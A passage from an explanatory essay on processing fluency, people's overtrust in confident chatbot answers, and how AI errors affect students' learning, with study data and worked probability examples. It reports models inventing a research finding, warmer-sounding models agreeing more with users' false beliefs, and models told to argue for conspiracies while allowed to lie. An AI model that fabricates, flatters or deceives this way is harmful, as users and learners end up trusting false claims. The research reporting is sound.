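Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by their likely effect on students. Some are easy to notice and mainly cause frustration, as when the feedback marked ten students' correct answer of 0.3021 euros as wrong and gave 30 cents as the right answer. Others are convincing explanations that are false or misleading, such as one that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with variables whose categories have none. A first-year student has little reason to question such an explanation, especially from a tool the course provides. The researchers based this division on their own reading of the errors and did not test which ones students noticed. At the end of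 the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful.

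## Why readers believe fluent answers

A student who doesn't know enough to check an explanation has to judge it by other features, such as how smoothly it reads. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a text "processing fluency." People tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true and that they have understood it, even when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth or understanding.

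### Ease as a sign of truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background and asked whether each one was true. Some were in colours that stood out clearly, and others were in colours that were harder to read. People judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the ease of reading alone made the difference.

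A likely reason readers mistake ease of reading for truth is that ease often does carry some information about it. A sentence is easier to take in when the reader has met it before, and a claim that many people repeat is probably more often true than one that nobody repeats. But repetition makes false claims easier to take in too. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists this "truth effect" and excessive reliance on automation among the weaknesses that make readers vulnerable to false but fluent text from language models.

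Fluency also affects how much students think they have learned. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues made two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly with notes. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember more, and they rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not learn significantly more.

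Each of these experiments changed only the presentation, either the colour of the print or the manner of the speaker. A chatbot's answer combines many features that could have a similar effect, including correct grammar, orderly paragraphs, an assured tone and a close fit to the question. The older experiments can't show how much each feature matters.

### A better cue for people than for models

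Among people, a fluent explanation is fair evidence of knowledge, because explaining something well usually takes knowledge. Someone who has not understood photosynthesis tends to hesitate or stay vague when a friend asks about it. The value of this evidence depends on how often right and wrong answers come with fluent explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

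Suppose a classmate is right 60% of the time, and explains 80% of the right answers fluently but only 40% of the wrong ones. Before the classmate explains an answer, the odds that it is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A fluent explanation multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, which gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. A halting explanation multiplies the original odds by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, which gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

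Now suppose a model is also right 60% of the time but writes fluently in 99% of both its right and wrong answers. The last ratio is 1, so the probability that a fluent answer is right stays at 60%. A reader who judges the model like the classmate will give almost every answer a 75% chance of being right, which is 15 points too high. The reader becomes overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

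It is reasonable to believe a model that is usually right. The mistake is to count the quality of its prose as further evidence.

Even among people, language use is only a moderately reliable sign of knowledge. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and Soni (2024) had one group answer general knowledge questions and describe images from categories such as cartoons and basketball. A second group read pairs of descriptions and decided which writer knew more. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers could use anything in the descriptions, including vocabulary and detail, so fluency alone may be a less reliable sign.

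Confidence has a similar weakness. A language researcher's article, *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (Bangor University, 2022), notes that confident speakers often know their subject, but that people can easily express certainty without any expertise. Experts may know exactly what they can't be sure about, and other people may confidently state nonsense because they believe it.

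Precise figures can mislead in the same way, since a person who gives one has usually looked it up. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper on using poetry to talk about environmental change. The summary stated that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had analysed poems from community workshops in Manchester and Bristol and had not examined memory. Illingworth noticed the error only from having co-written the paper. Other readers would have had to check the paper itself, because nothing in the style of the summary showed that the finding was invented.

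One objection is that models' wording does vary, since they sometimes hedge or decline to answer. In Kumaran's experiments, every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. The wording of an answer can therefore give readers some information about its accuracy, but its fluency gives them very little.

Some features of style may even accompany higher error rates. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions. In the formula, warmth in these models would have a ratio below 1, so a reader who compared the two versions should have trusted the friendlier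 one less.

People also assume that some abilities go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who corrects other people's grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, without ever having asked. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people form beliefs about language models in much the same way. A student who gets a good explanation of a hard theorem may therefore expect the model to get an easy date right, although the two answers depend on different information.

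Other ways of judging a source don't transfer easily to chatbots either. A beginner choosing between two human experts can compare their qualifications and records, find out who else agrees and consider what each has to gain. But a chatbot with an excellent record in mathematics may be unreliable on local history, and a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

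### Readers' confidence and the model's

If readers take confident prose at face value, they should be more confident in a model's answers than the model's internal confidence warrants. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States, who saw only the model's explanation for each answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's, and the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

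GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option on the exam questions, and by P(True), the probability it gave to its own answer being true, on the trivia questions. People without specialist knowledge score close to chance on these exam questions, so most readers had to rely on the explanation, as a student often does.

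In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in each model's default style. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

Part of the overestimate may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted a fairly even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. Readers used to a more reliable assistant would have overestimated these models' accuracy even if the prose had no effect on them.

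The default explanations could leave out much of the model's doubt about the trivia questions. The 336 questions were spread evenly over four ranges of the model's confidence: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Even if every answer had been at the top of its range, average confidence would have been only 62.5%, just below the model's accuracy of 63%. The model's internal signal was therefore not overconfident overall, so readers' excess confidence came from the explanations or from their own expectations.

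The second experiment separates the effect of wording from those expectations. Another 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy. Expressions of doubt also changed readers' confidence. Since the researchers varied the wording themselves, neither result depends on how hard the questions were.

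Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation opened with doubt when confidence was low and with certainty when it was high. This narrowed both gaps. Readers became less overconfident, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones because the wording now distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones.

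When an answer's wording matches the model's internal confidence, a reader who knows nothing about the subject and relies only on that wording can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence does. If the model is sure of a misconception, the wording will present it as certain.

The researchers also rewrote the explanations to fit the models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users can't see. The three models are old now, but GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own wrong answers highly, so misplaced confidence is still a problem.

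### Fluency against accuracy

Most of Steyvers' readers could not have recognised a wrong answer. Participants in an experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands should have had a better chance, because they had first passed a quiz on the subject. The researchers varied whether a chatbot wrote fluently and whether it hallucinated. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

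This comparison reveals more than it may seem to. Call the four average ratings FR (fluent and right), FW (fluent and wrong), CR (curt and right) and CW (curt and wrong). The average effect of fluency minus the average effect of accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[(FR+FW)-(CR+CW)\big]-\tfrac12\big[(FR+CR)-(FW+CW)\big] = FW - CR$$

This difference is zero if the fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, right one get the same rating, which means that fluent writing raised the rating exactly as much as being right did. On a ten-point scale, for example, the curt, wrong chatbot might get 5, the fluent, right one 7, and the other two 6 each.

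The equation would also hold if neither fluency nor accuracy had any effect, but the university attributes the hallucinating chatbot's credibility to its fluent language. Ratings can be equal even when readers take errors into account. In the example, people rate a fluent chatbot lower when it is wrong, but its style makes up for the loss.

Someone who passes a quiz can still miss a particular mistake, so the result probably combines errors that readers missed with errors that they noticed and forgave. A student new to the subject is worse off, because accuracy can affect a rating only if the reader can detect it.

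When checking takes a lot of effort, even people assigned to find errors may judge answers by their style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the growing difficulty may not be the only cause.

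### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Students can avoid some errors by admitting that they don't know an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI changes how willing people are to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

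When a model is usually right, following its advice is sensible, so it is hard to tell reasonable trust from excessive trust. The researchers therefore chose questions about details that people rarely write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. They did not show participants the model's name.

In Study 1a, with 314 people, participants abstained on 36% of the questions when they had no AI and on 6% when they could consult it. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used stored wrong answers from the model. Abstention fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

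The three larger studies also measured how many answers were right. Half of the participants in each study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to consult the AI. In Study 4, its answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in many search engines. The shares of wrong answers in the table equal 100% minus the published shares of abstentions and right answers.

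| Study | Money at stake | Without AI: abstained / right / wrong | With AI: abstained / right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% / 28% / 55% | 1% / 10% / 89% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 33% / 46% | 2% / 17% / 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% / 28% / 40% | 2% / 11% / 87% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% / 27% / 32% | 8% / 16% / 76% |
| 4 | No | 35% / 27% / 38% | 1% / 7% / 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% / 27% / 34% | 7% / 14% / 79% |

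In Study 2, when no money was at stake, seeing the AI's answers raised people's wrong answers by 34 percentage points, while abstentions fell by 16 points and right answers by 18. On balance, over half of the extra errors replaced right answers, so some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could have guessed, for the AI's.

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question, from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of answers right, so they were barely overconfident if the scale is read as a percentage. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were right, an overconfidence of about 66 points.

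People usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when moving halfway would have been more accurate. Advice that conflicts with someone's view also normally lowers their confidence, but in these experiments, access to advice that was usually wrong raised it.

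### What payments changed

Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI somewhat less. In Study 2, they consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payments. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, the averages were 4.53 with payments and 5.27 without. Payments raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three studies, but among people without AI only in Study 2.

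Abstention recovered much less. Among people with AI, it did not rise significantly in Study 2 and rose by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4. It remained far below the level among people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on abstention, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies. Payments and AI seemed to affect abstention separately, and the effect of AI was much larger.

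The payments follow the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for testing models, with a penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Anyone who abstained on all six questions would have lost nothing. By the table's figures, the average participant would have lost 36 to 39 cents with AI and 3 to 8 cents without it, so both groups guessed too often.

Since payments changed people's behaviour, at least some of the deference came from a lack of effort. The basic fee was only £0.30, and copying an answer is an easy way to finish a dull task. The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as abstentions, so some of the abstentions among people without AI may have come from boredom. This would make the fall in abstention look larger than the change in people's judgement. A lack of effort doesn't easily explain why people with AI were so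 confident, though.

### How far these results apply

Step 3.5 Flash is a weak model for this purpose. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often got the others right. If people had deferred as much to one of these models, their scores would probably have risen.

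A confidence of 76 might be a fair estimate for someone who is used to a good assistant. The participants mistakenly applied it to questions where the assistant was nearly always wrong, and the answers did little to help them notice. No one has tested whether abstention falls as far when the advice is usually right. If it does, abstaining less may be sensible on most questions but harmful on the few where the model is wrong.

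The experiments also don't isolate fluency, because they compared giving people an answer with giving them none, rather than comparing fluent answers with clumsy ones. In Study 1a, the researchers instructed the model to answer briefly, and the later studies reused its responses, so people deferred to short answers even without long, polished explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or took the answer's fluency as a reason not to stop and think.

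In related experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong answers. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payments nor time pressure removed this effect, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Their experiments recorded whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would have preferred to abstain. Together, the two sets of experiments make it unlikely that the rise in confidence is limited to questions about films.

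This problem may predate chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. A search can at least turn up sources that disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

### Arguments for false claims

Wrong answers might be less convincing if people could discuss them, because a false claim should be harder to defend. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was instructed to argue for or against it and allowed to lie.

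Across several leading models, the researchers found that the truth had no consistent advantage in persuading people. The models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it. Compared with people who talked to a model arguing against the conspiracy, those who talked to the misleading version rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

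Some of the results favoured the truth. Arguments against conspiracies produced more large changes in belief than arguments for them, and had a much greater effect on the social media posts participants wrote as an exercise. Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

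A model trying to persuade someone differs from one that makes a mistake in a chemistry explanation. Still, a student who asks a chatbot to justify a wrong answer may get reasons as fluent as the answer. The experiment gives reason not to treat a model's good argument as an independent check on its claim.

### Trust in the source

Whether readers believe an answer depends on who they think wrote it as well as on the text. *When machines seem more credible than humans* (Euro Security, 2026) describes a study by the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people rated answers from AI systems as more credible than human answers with identical content. Fluency can't explain the difference, since the words were the same.

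Some people start out suspicious of machines, but a chatbot's manner can weaken their suspicion. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study in which a more conversational style raised trust even in false information. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their own characteristics. Some always used the available fact-checking tools, and others never did.

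## What wrong answers do to students

Checking an answer is harder for students than for most other readers, because recognising a mistake often takes the knowledge they are trying to gain. Suppose a chatbot tells a beginner in statistics that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the result is a fluke. A statistician would object, because a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The beginner has no definition to compare the claim with. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) adds that novices are less skilled at evaluating answers, so they tend to miss subtle errors such as flawed reasoning.

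Students can make up for some of this by looking things up, if they think to do it.

### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners catch errors when they have the means to check. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors about the course topics, and placed it in a learning environment similar to online course sites such as Coursera. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. A button under every chatbot response let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

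*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) found that learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in the group whose chatbot made none. The errors therefore seem to have at least halved the share of problems learners got right. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at a task, probably because people who get problems wrong blame themselves when they have no reason to blame the chatbot.

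Li and colleagues call their study quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not assigned to groups entirely at random, and they used a statistical model to estimate the effect of the errors. A learner who noticed an error but didn't press the button counts as having missed it. The planted errors concerned the topics of the practice problems, so the fall in accuracy shows that learners used the false information. It doesn't show whether they would still have believed it a month later.

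Interviews and surveys suggested why so few people checked. Some learners compared each response with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner may know too little to see any conflict, and one with a misconception may see a conflict only when the chatbot is right. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because it was so fluent. Learners who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors. A later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), also mentions cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains. Looking up a definition takes time that a learner could use to finish the next problem.

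Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Errors reduced accuracy more among women and people who knew less about statistics. Reporting and accuracy are separate measures, so errors can reduce a group's accuracy more even if the group is no worse at spotting them.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a student gets 20 answers from a chatbot and 2 are wrong. If the student has a 15% chance of catching each error and believes everything else, the average number of errors believed is

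$$2 \times (1 - 0.15) = 1.7$$

If the chances of missing each error are independent, the student misses both 72% of the time (0.85²) and catches both only 2% of the time. On average, the student believes 19.7 answers, of which 1.7 (8.6%) are wrong. Without checking, 10% of the answers the student believes would be wrong.

More generally, a student who receives N answers with an error rate e and catches a share d of the errors believes Ne(1 − d) false answers. Halving the 1.7 would require cutting the chatbot's error rate from 10% to 5% or raising the student's detection rate from 15% to 57.5%. The calculation assumes that students believe every error they don't report, so it overestimates false beliefs if some students remained unsure.

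### When students know that an answer may be wrong

Students do much better when they are asked to judge answers. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to mechanics and electromagnetism questions, two of which were wrong. The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%).

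At those rates, the student with 20 answers would on average believe only 0.16 of the 2 wrong answers but reject 3.8 of the 18 right ones. Suspicion can therefore harm students too, although a student who rejects a right answer may at least look it up.

The difference between catching 15% of errors and catching 92% probably has several causes. Deutsch and Oca's students had to judge every solution, and all of them had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. The learners in the statistics study were trying to solve problems, and checking the chatbot was a side task. The survey also included only two wrong solutions, so the 92% figure could be quite different for other errors.

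Students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgments, with a correlation of −0.36. The number of correct judgments could only range from 0 to 4, and the correlation doesn't show whether using AI weakens judgment or whether students with weaker judgment use AI more.

Errors in more advanced work are harder to find, even for students who know they are there. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe an exam in a power engineering course at Georgia Tech, taken mostly by final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. The exam included a solution by OpenAI's o1 model with three errors, which students had to find, explain and correct.

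| Errors found | Students (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11 | 37% |
| Two | 5 | 17% |
| One | 7 | 23% |
| None | 7 | 23% |

The main error shows why. Some of the power in an alternating-current circuit, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the source and the equipment without doing useful work. In the exam problem, the equipment's need for reactive power varied from −36 to 60 units. Students had to cancel as much of it as possible with an inductor and a capacitor that a switch could connect or disconnect. This design fully cancels one value when the switch is open and another when it is closed. For any other value, the amount left over is the difference between that value and the nearer of the two.

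The model chose to cancel the extremes, −36 and 60. This looks natural, but it leaves a remainder of 48 at the midpoint, 12. Cancelling −12 and 36 instead leaves no more than 24 anywhere in the range. Engineers measure the result by the power factor, which is best at 1:

$$\text{power factor} = \frac{P}{\sqrt{P^2 + Q^2}}$$

P is the useful power, 50 watts, and Q is the remainder. The worst power factor is 0.72 for the model's design and 0.90 for the best one. Almost all the model's calculations followed correctly from its choice of the two extremes, so a student who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the main error. The model's answer also had the wrong value for the largest remainder in its own design, a mistake a student could find by arithmetic. It also included the false claim that no better design was possible.

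One student solved the problem before looking at the model's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is usually a good check, but it fails when students and models tend to make the same mistake. A second model is likewise a weak check when models share errors.

An earlier class, in 2023, found GPT-4's errors more easily. Its solution to a similar problem contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The students and the problems were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes sense that better models leave errors that are harder to find. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, while students' detection rate falls from 75% to 37.5%. A student with 20 answers would still believe an average of 0.5 wrong answers, the same as before.

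OpenAI's next reasoning model after o1, o3, solved both classes' power factor problems essentially correctly, although it still struggled with another problem from the 2023 course. The class results are therefore evidence of how students handle subtle errors, but they don't measure how often current models make them.

Finding an error was also easier than correcting it. In 2023, 18 of the 28 students failed to give a fully correct solution. In 2025, 8 of the 30 corrected everything, and another 7 corrected all but a minor part.

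### Wrong feedback that did not prevent learning

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) got a result that seems to contradict the statistics study. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, which contained errors none of the time in one group, half the time in another and every time in the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the learning gain was the difference between the average scores.

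The learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. Learners with always-wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and learned from the extra thought. Some of the results fit this explanation. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and because assignment was random, the faulty feedback probably caused the extra time and confusion. But the researchers didn't vary time or noticing separately, so the experiment can't show that either one produced the learning. A group that spent just as long on the problems without feedback would have helped test the role of time.

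Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback. If noticing errors led to learning, they should have gained more than others from always-wrong feedback, but prior knowledge had no significant influence on gains. This result counts somewhat against the explanation, though the test was not strong, since each group had only about 63 people and those who start with high scores have less room to improve.

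There are other possible explanations. Feedback with an error can still be useful, for example if it gives the right formula but gets the arithmetic wrong. Every group saw the same questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why one group gained more than another, but a learner who puzzled over those questions for longer might improve on them without being able to solve new ones. A test with new questions would show whether people had learned the method.

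The group with errors in half of its feedback most resembles students using a real chatbot, and it did not improve significantly. Learners may notice when feedback is always wrong but trust feedback that is often right. That would reconcile this experiment with the statistics study, where learners missed most of the errors. But a gain that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that this group learned less than the other two.

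It is unclear how useful learners found the faulty feedback, because Steinbach and colleagues contradict themselves in their abstract. They write that learners rated always-wrong feedback as more useful than the other two kinds, but later that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Showing students an answer and an explanation

An explanation could help a student notice that an answer is wrong, or it could make the wrong answer more convincing. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o's answers and explanations affected students in two Master's courses at a German university, 36 in data visualisation and 34 in computer vision. Each student took the same multiple-choice test twice. One group saw the answers and explanations on the first attempt, another saw them on the second, and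 a third never saw them. The researchers deliberately included questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

The table compares the students who saw the model's answers only on the second attempt with those who never saw them.

| Course | GPT-4o's score | Saw answers on second attempt: first → second | Never saw answers: first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation | 90.0% | 80.9% → 85.5% | 79.3% → 80.7% |
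| Computer vision | 84.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 91.4% → 91.8% |

In both courses, students' scores moved towards the model's once they saw its answers. Scores rose where the model had done better than the students and fell slightly where it had done worse. This would happen if students sometimes followed the model but couldn't tell when it was right.

The evidence for that pattern is weak. The smallest group had 9 students and the largest had 15 or 16, and the fall in computer vision came from two students. The main statistical tests showed no significant effect of the answers and explanations on performance in either course, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. It also measured only how students answered a test and did not measure what they learned from it.

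### Harm from errors and harm from reliance

A chatbot could reduce learning even if it never made a mistake, because copying a solution takes less thought than working one out. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment's four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, a teacher explained a topic, students practised with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took an exam on similar problems without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

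A control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice score, relative to control | Exam score, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

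Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The chat logs support this, since most students just asked for the answer. But GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. According to The Hechinger Report, its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. Some students may therefore have done worse on the exam because they had practised a wrong method, not just because they had practised too little.

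Comparing GPT Tutor with GPT Base doesn't show whether reliance or wrong answers did more harm, because the tools differed in two ways. GPT Tutor made students do more of the work, and it had the right solutions. Separating the two effects would require testing two more versions, one that gives complete and correct solutions and one that gives hints containing errors. If the version with correct solutions lowered exam scores as much as GPT Base did, reliance alone would be enough to explain the harm.

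The statistics study comes closer to isolating the effect of errors, because it compared learners whose chatbot made errors with learners whose chatbot did not. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* describes seven experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of relying on a chatbot. More than 10,000 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research topics such as growing a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT gained shallower knowledge, even when the researchers gave both groups identical facts, so errors can't explain the difference. However, the participants were not preparing for an exam, and a summary is not the same as a worked solution.

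AI help does not have to reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared ChatGPT's hints with human tutors' hints and with no help, using 274 participants and four areas of mathematics. ChatGPT's hints produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help, and did not differ significantly from the human hints. The researchers had removed wrong answers first, so the result shows the effect of accurate hints. KQED reports that ChatGPT's error rate in statistics was 29%, which fell to 13% when the researchers filtered out mistakes by checking whether repeated answers agreed.

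Some tutoring systems now make far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which experts supervised a tutor based on Google's LearnLM model. A review of the 3,617 messages the tutor drafted found five factual errors, or about one in 720. For a student using a system like that, reliance is probably a bigger danger than false information. A student who asks obscure questions of a general chatbot that has no search tool still faces both dangers.

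Students may not notice the harm from relying on a model, just as they may not notice its errors. In the Turkish school, those who used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, but they scored lower on the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than the control group, but their exam scores were about the same.

### Whether misconceptions last

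Little is known about how long students keep believing a chatbot's errors. Bastani and colleagues measured only short-term results, and the accuracy figures in the statistics study come from practice problems. Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects among the questions for future research. To find out, researchers would have to test students weeks after a lesson and look for the specific errors the chatbot made.

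The nearest evidence is about memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people answered 10 questions about an article's main points and 5 about misinformation. Those who had discussed the article with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group and the fewest true ones. A false detail about an article is simpler than a misunderstanding of a concept such as the p-value. A misunderstood concept might do more damage because a student will use it to make sense of later lessons, but using it might also reveal the mistake sooner.

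How much a wrong answer harms a student probably depends largely on whether anyone corrects it. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the effect of misleading conversations. But a student who believes a chatbot's mistake gets no correction unless a teacher, exam or textbook happens to supply one. The risk is greatest when a student's own wrong answer is marked as right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), which found that this harms learning because students have difficulty detecting such marking errors.

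In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computer science student was asked to describe what a piece of code did and wrote that it copied a list and left out everything that was not text. The code actually left out the text. The AI tutor accepted the description, and the student realised the mistake only after seeing the tutor's example answers. The student called the tutor's error "expected" and put it down to AI having a poor memory. Other participants who noticed a mistake also rated the tutor lower, but they usually played the mistake down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Catching one error may therefore do little to make a student check the next answer.

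## What helps students catch errors

Students who seldom check answers may do so if the chatbot reminds them. Developers and teachers can also remove some errors before students see them, or train students to look for errors. These measures take time, and some make students doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Warnings

The easiest measure is to put a written warning next to each answer. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 419 adults in the United States. They had GPT-3.5 write three versions of its answers to general questions, one true, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For a question about the sun's colour when viewed from space, the true answer was white and the minor error was pale violet. The major error was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies keep the colour secret. Each participant rated the accuracy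 of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answers | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | Errors identified without warning | Errors identified with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

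The average participant identified about 4.4 of the 12 wrong answers without the warning and 5.3 with it. The warning did not lower ratings of the true answers.

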